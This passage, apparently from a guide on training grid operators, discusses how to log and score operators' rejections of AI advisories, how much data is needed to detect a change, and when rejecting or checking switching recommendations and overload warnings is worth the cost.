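A utility could use similar scoring after operators return to work. For each advisory, the log would need to record the advice, the state of the grid at that moment, the deadline, what the operator did and when, and the reason for any rejection. Engineers would later decide whether the advice had been correct, preferably without knowing what the operator had done. They could then calculate how often operators rejected correct advice or were late to act on it, and compare the rate before and after a training course.

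The number of overrides doesn't show how many were mistakes. Mishra and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the overrides in their car-price experiment were mistakes, but they could tell only because they knew the right answers.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) gives an example of such a log from education. The researchers sorted 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT about quiz questions. In 46 of them (14.6 per cent), students ignored correct advice and answered wrongly. In another 66, students followed correct advice but still answered wrongly. A log that recorded only whether students accepted the advice would have counted those 66 as successes. Although the correct answers were known, the 14.6 per cent is a share of all conversations, so it isn't the rate at which students rejected correct advice.

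Utilities will usually have less data and less certain answers. Suppose a training course raises the share of correct advisories that operators reject from 5 to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change by the usual statistical standard, engineers need roughly 140 correct advisories from before the course and 140 from after it. An operator who gets one correct advisory a week would take more than five years to supply them. Twenty such operators would take about 14 weeks, but the pooled figure wouldn't show which of them had changed. If the operators differed a lot, the utility would need even more data.

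Cases are harder to deal with when no one knows whether the tool was right. If an operator accepts a redispatch recommendation and no overload follows, the advice may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. If the operator rejects it and changes the switching instead, avoiding an overload doesn't show that the tool was wrong. Rerunning the saved case can settle some of these questions, but not if the saved measurements were wrong.

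Suppose that operators reject 100 of 500 advisories and engineers can judge only 40 of the rejections. They find that 24 of those 40 advisories were correct and 16 were wrong. The other 60 cases may be the difficult ones, so the engineers cannot assume that 60 per cent of all the rejections were mistakes. Operators could have rejected anywhere between 24 and 84 correct advisories.

Override logs are more useful for finding cases to discuss than for ranking operators. If operators often reject one tool's advice and give the reason "usually wrong", but engineers find that most of the rejected advice was right, the company has found a likely case of disuse. It should avoid setting a target for fewer overrides, because operators can meet it by accepting bad advice.

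### Is some excess caution worth its cost?

Some trainers may reasonably prefer Trainee B to someone who follows advice too easily. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that, for community health workers, over-reliance is the first error to design against. If a worker rejects a correct answer, the system has merely failed to help, because the worker falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, but a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose.

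The argument also applies well to switching recommendations. Suppose a correct recommendation saves $20,000 in congestion costs, a wrong one could start a cascade that costs $50 million, and the tool errs once in 300 times. Rejecting all 300 recommendations would then be better than accepting them all, because it would give up about $6 million in savings to avoid a $50 million loss. But if a $500 check reliably exposes the error, checking all 300 costs only $150,000 and keeps nearly all of the savings. The danger of a blackout is therefore a reason to check recommendations before switching. It justifies rejecting untested advice only when no adequate check is available.

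The health argument assumes that the fallback is safe, so it doesn't hold for warnings. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance. This could easily be true of overload warnings, since an operator who dismisses a correct one leaves the grid in danger. The contingency tool described earlier gives 95 true alerts for every 100 real overloads. If Trainee B treated those alerts like the correct advisories in the exercise, about 40 of the 95 would go unanswered.

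Neither paper is about power grids, so we can't tell from them how often either mistake causes a blackout. Trainers can still set different rules for the two kinds of advice. Operators should check a risky switching recommendation before carrying it out, and check a warning before dismissing it. If there is no time to check a warning and the remedy is cheap and safe, they should act on it.
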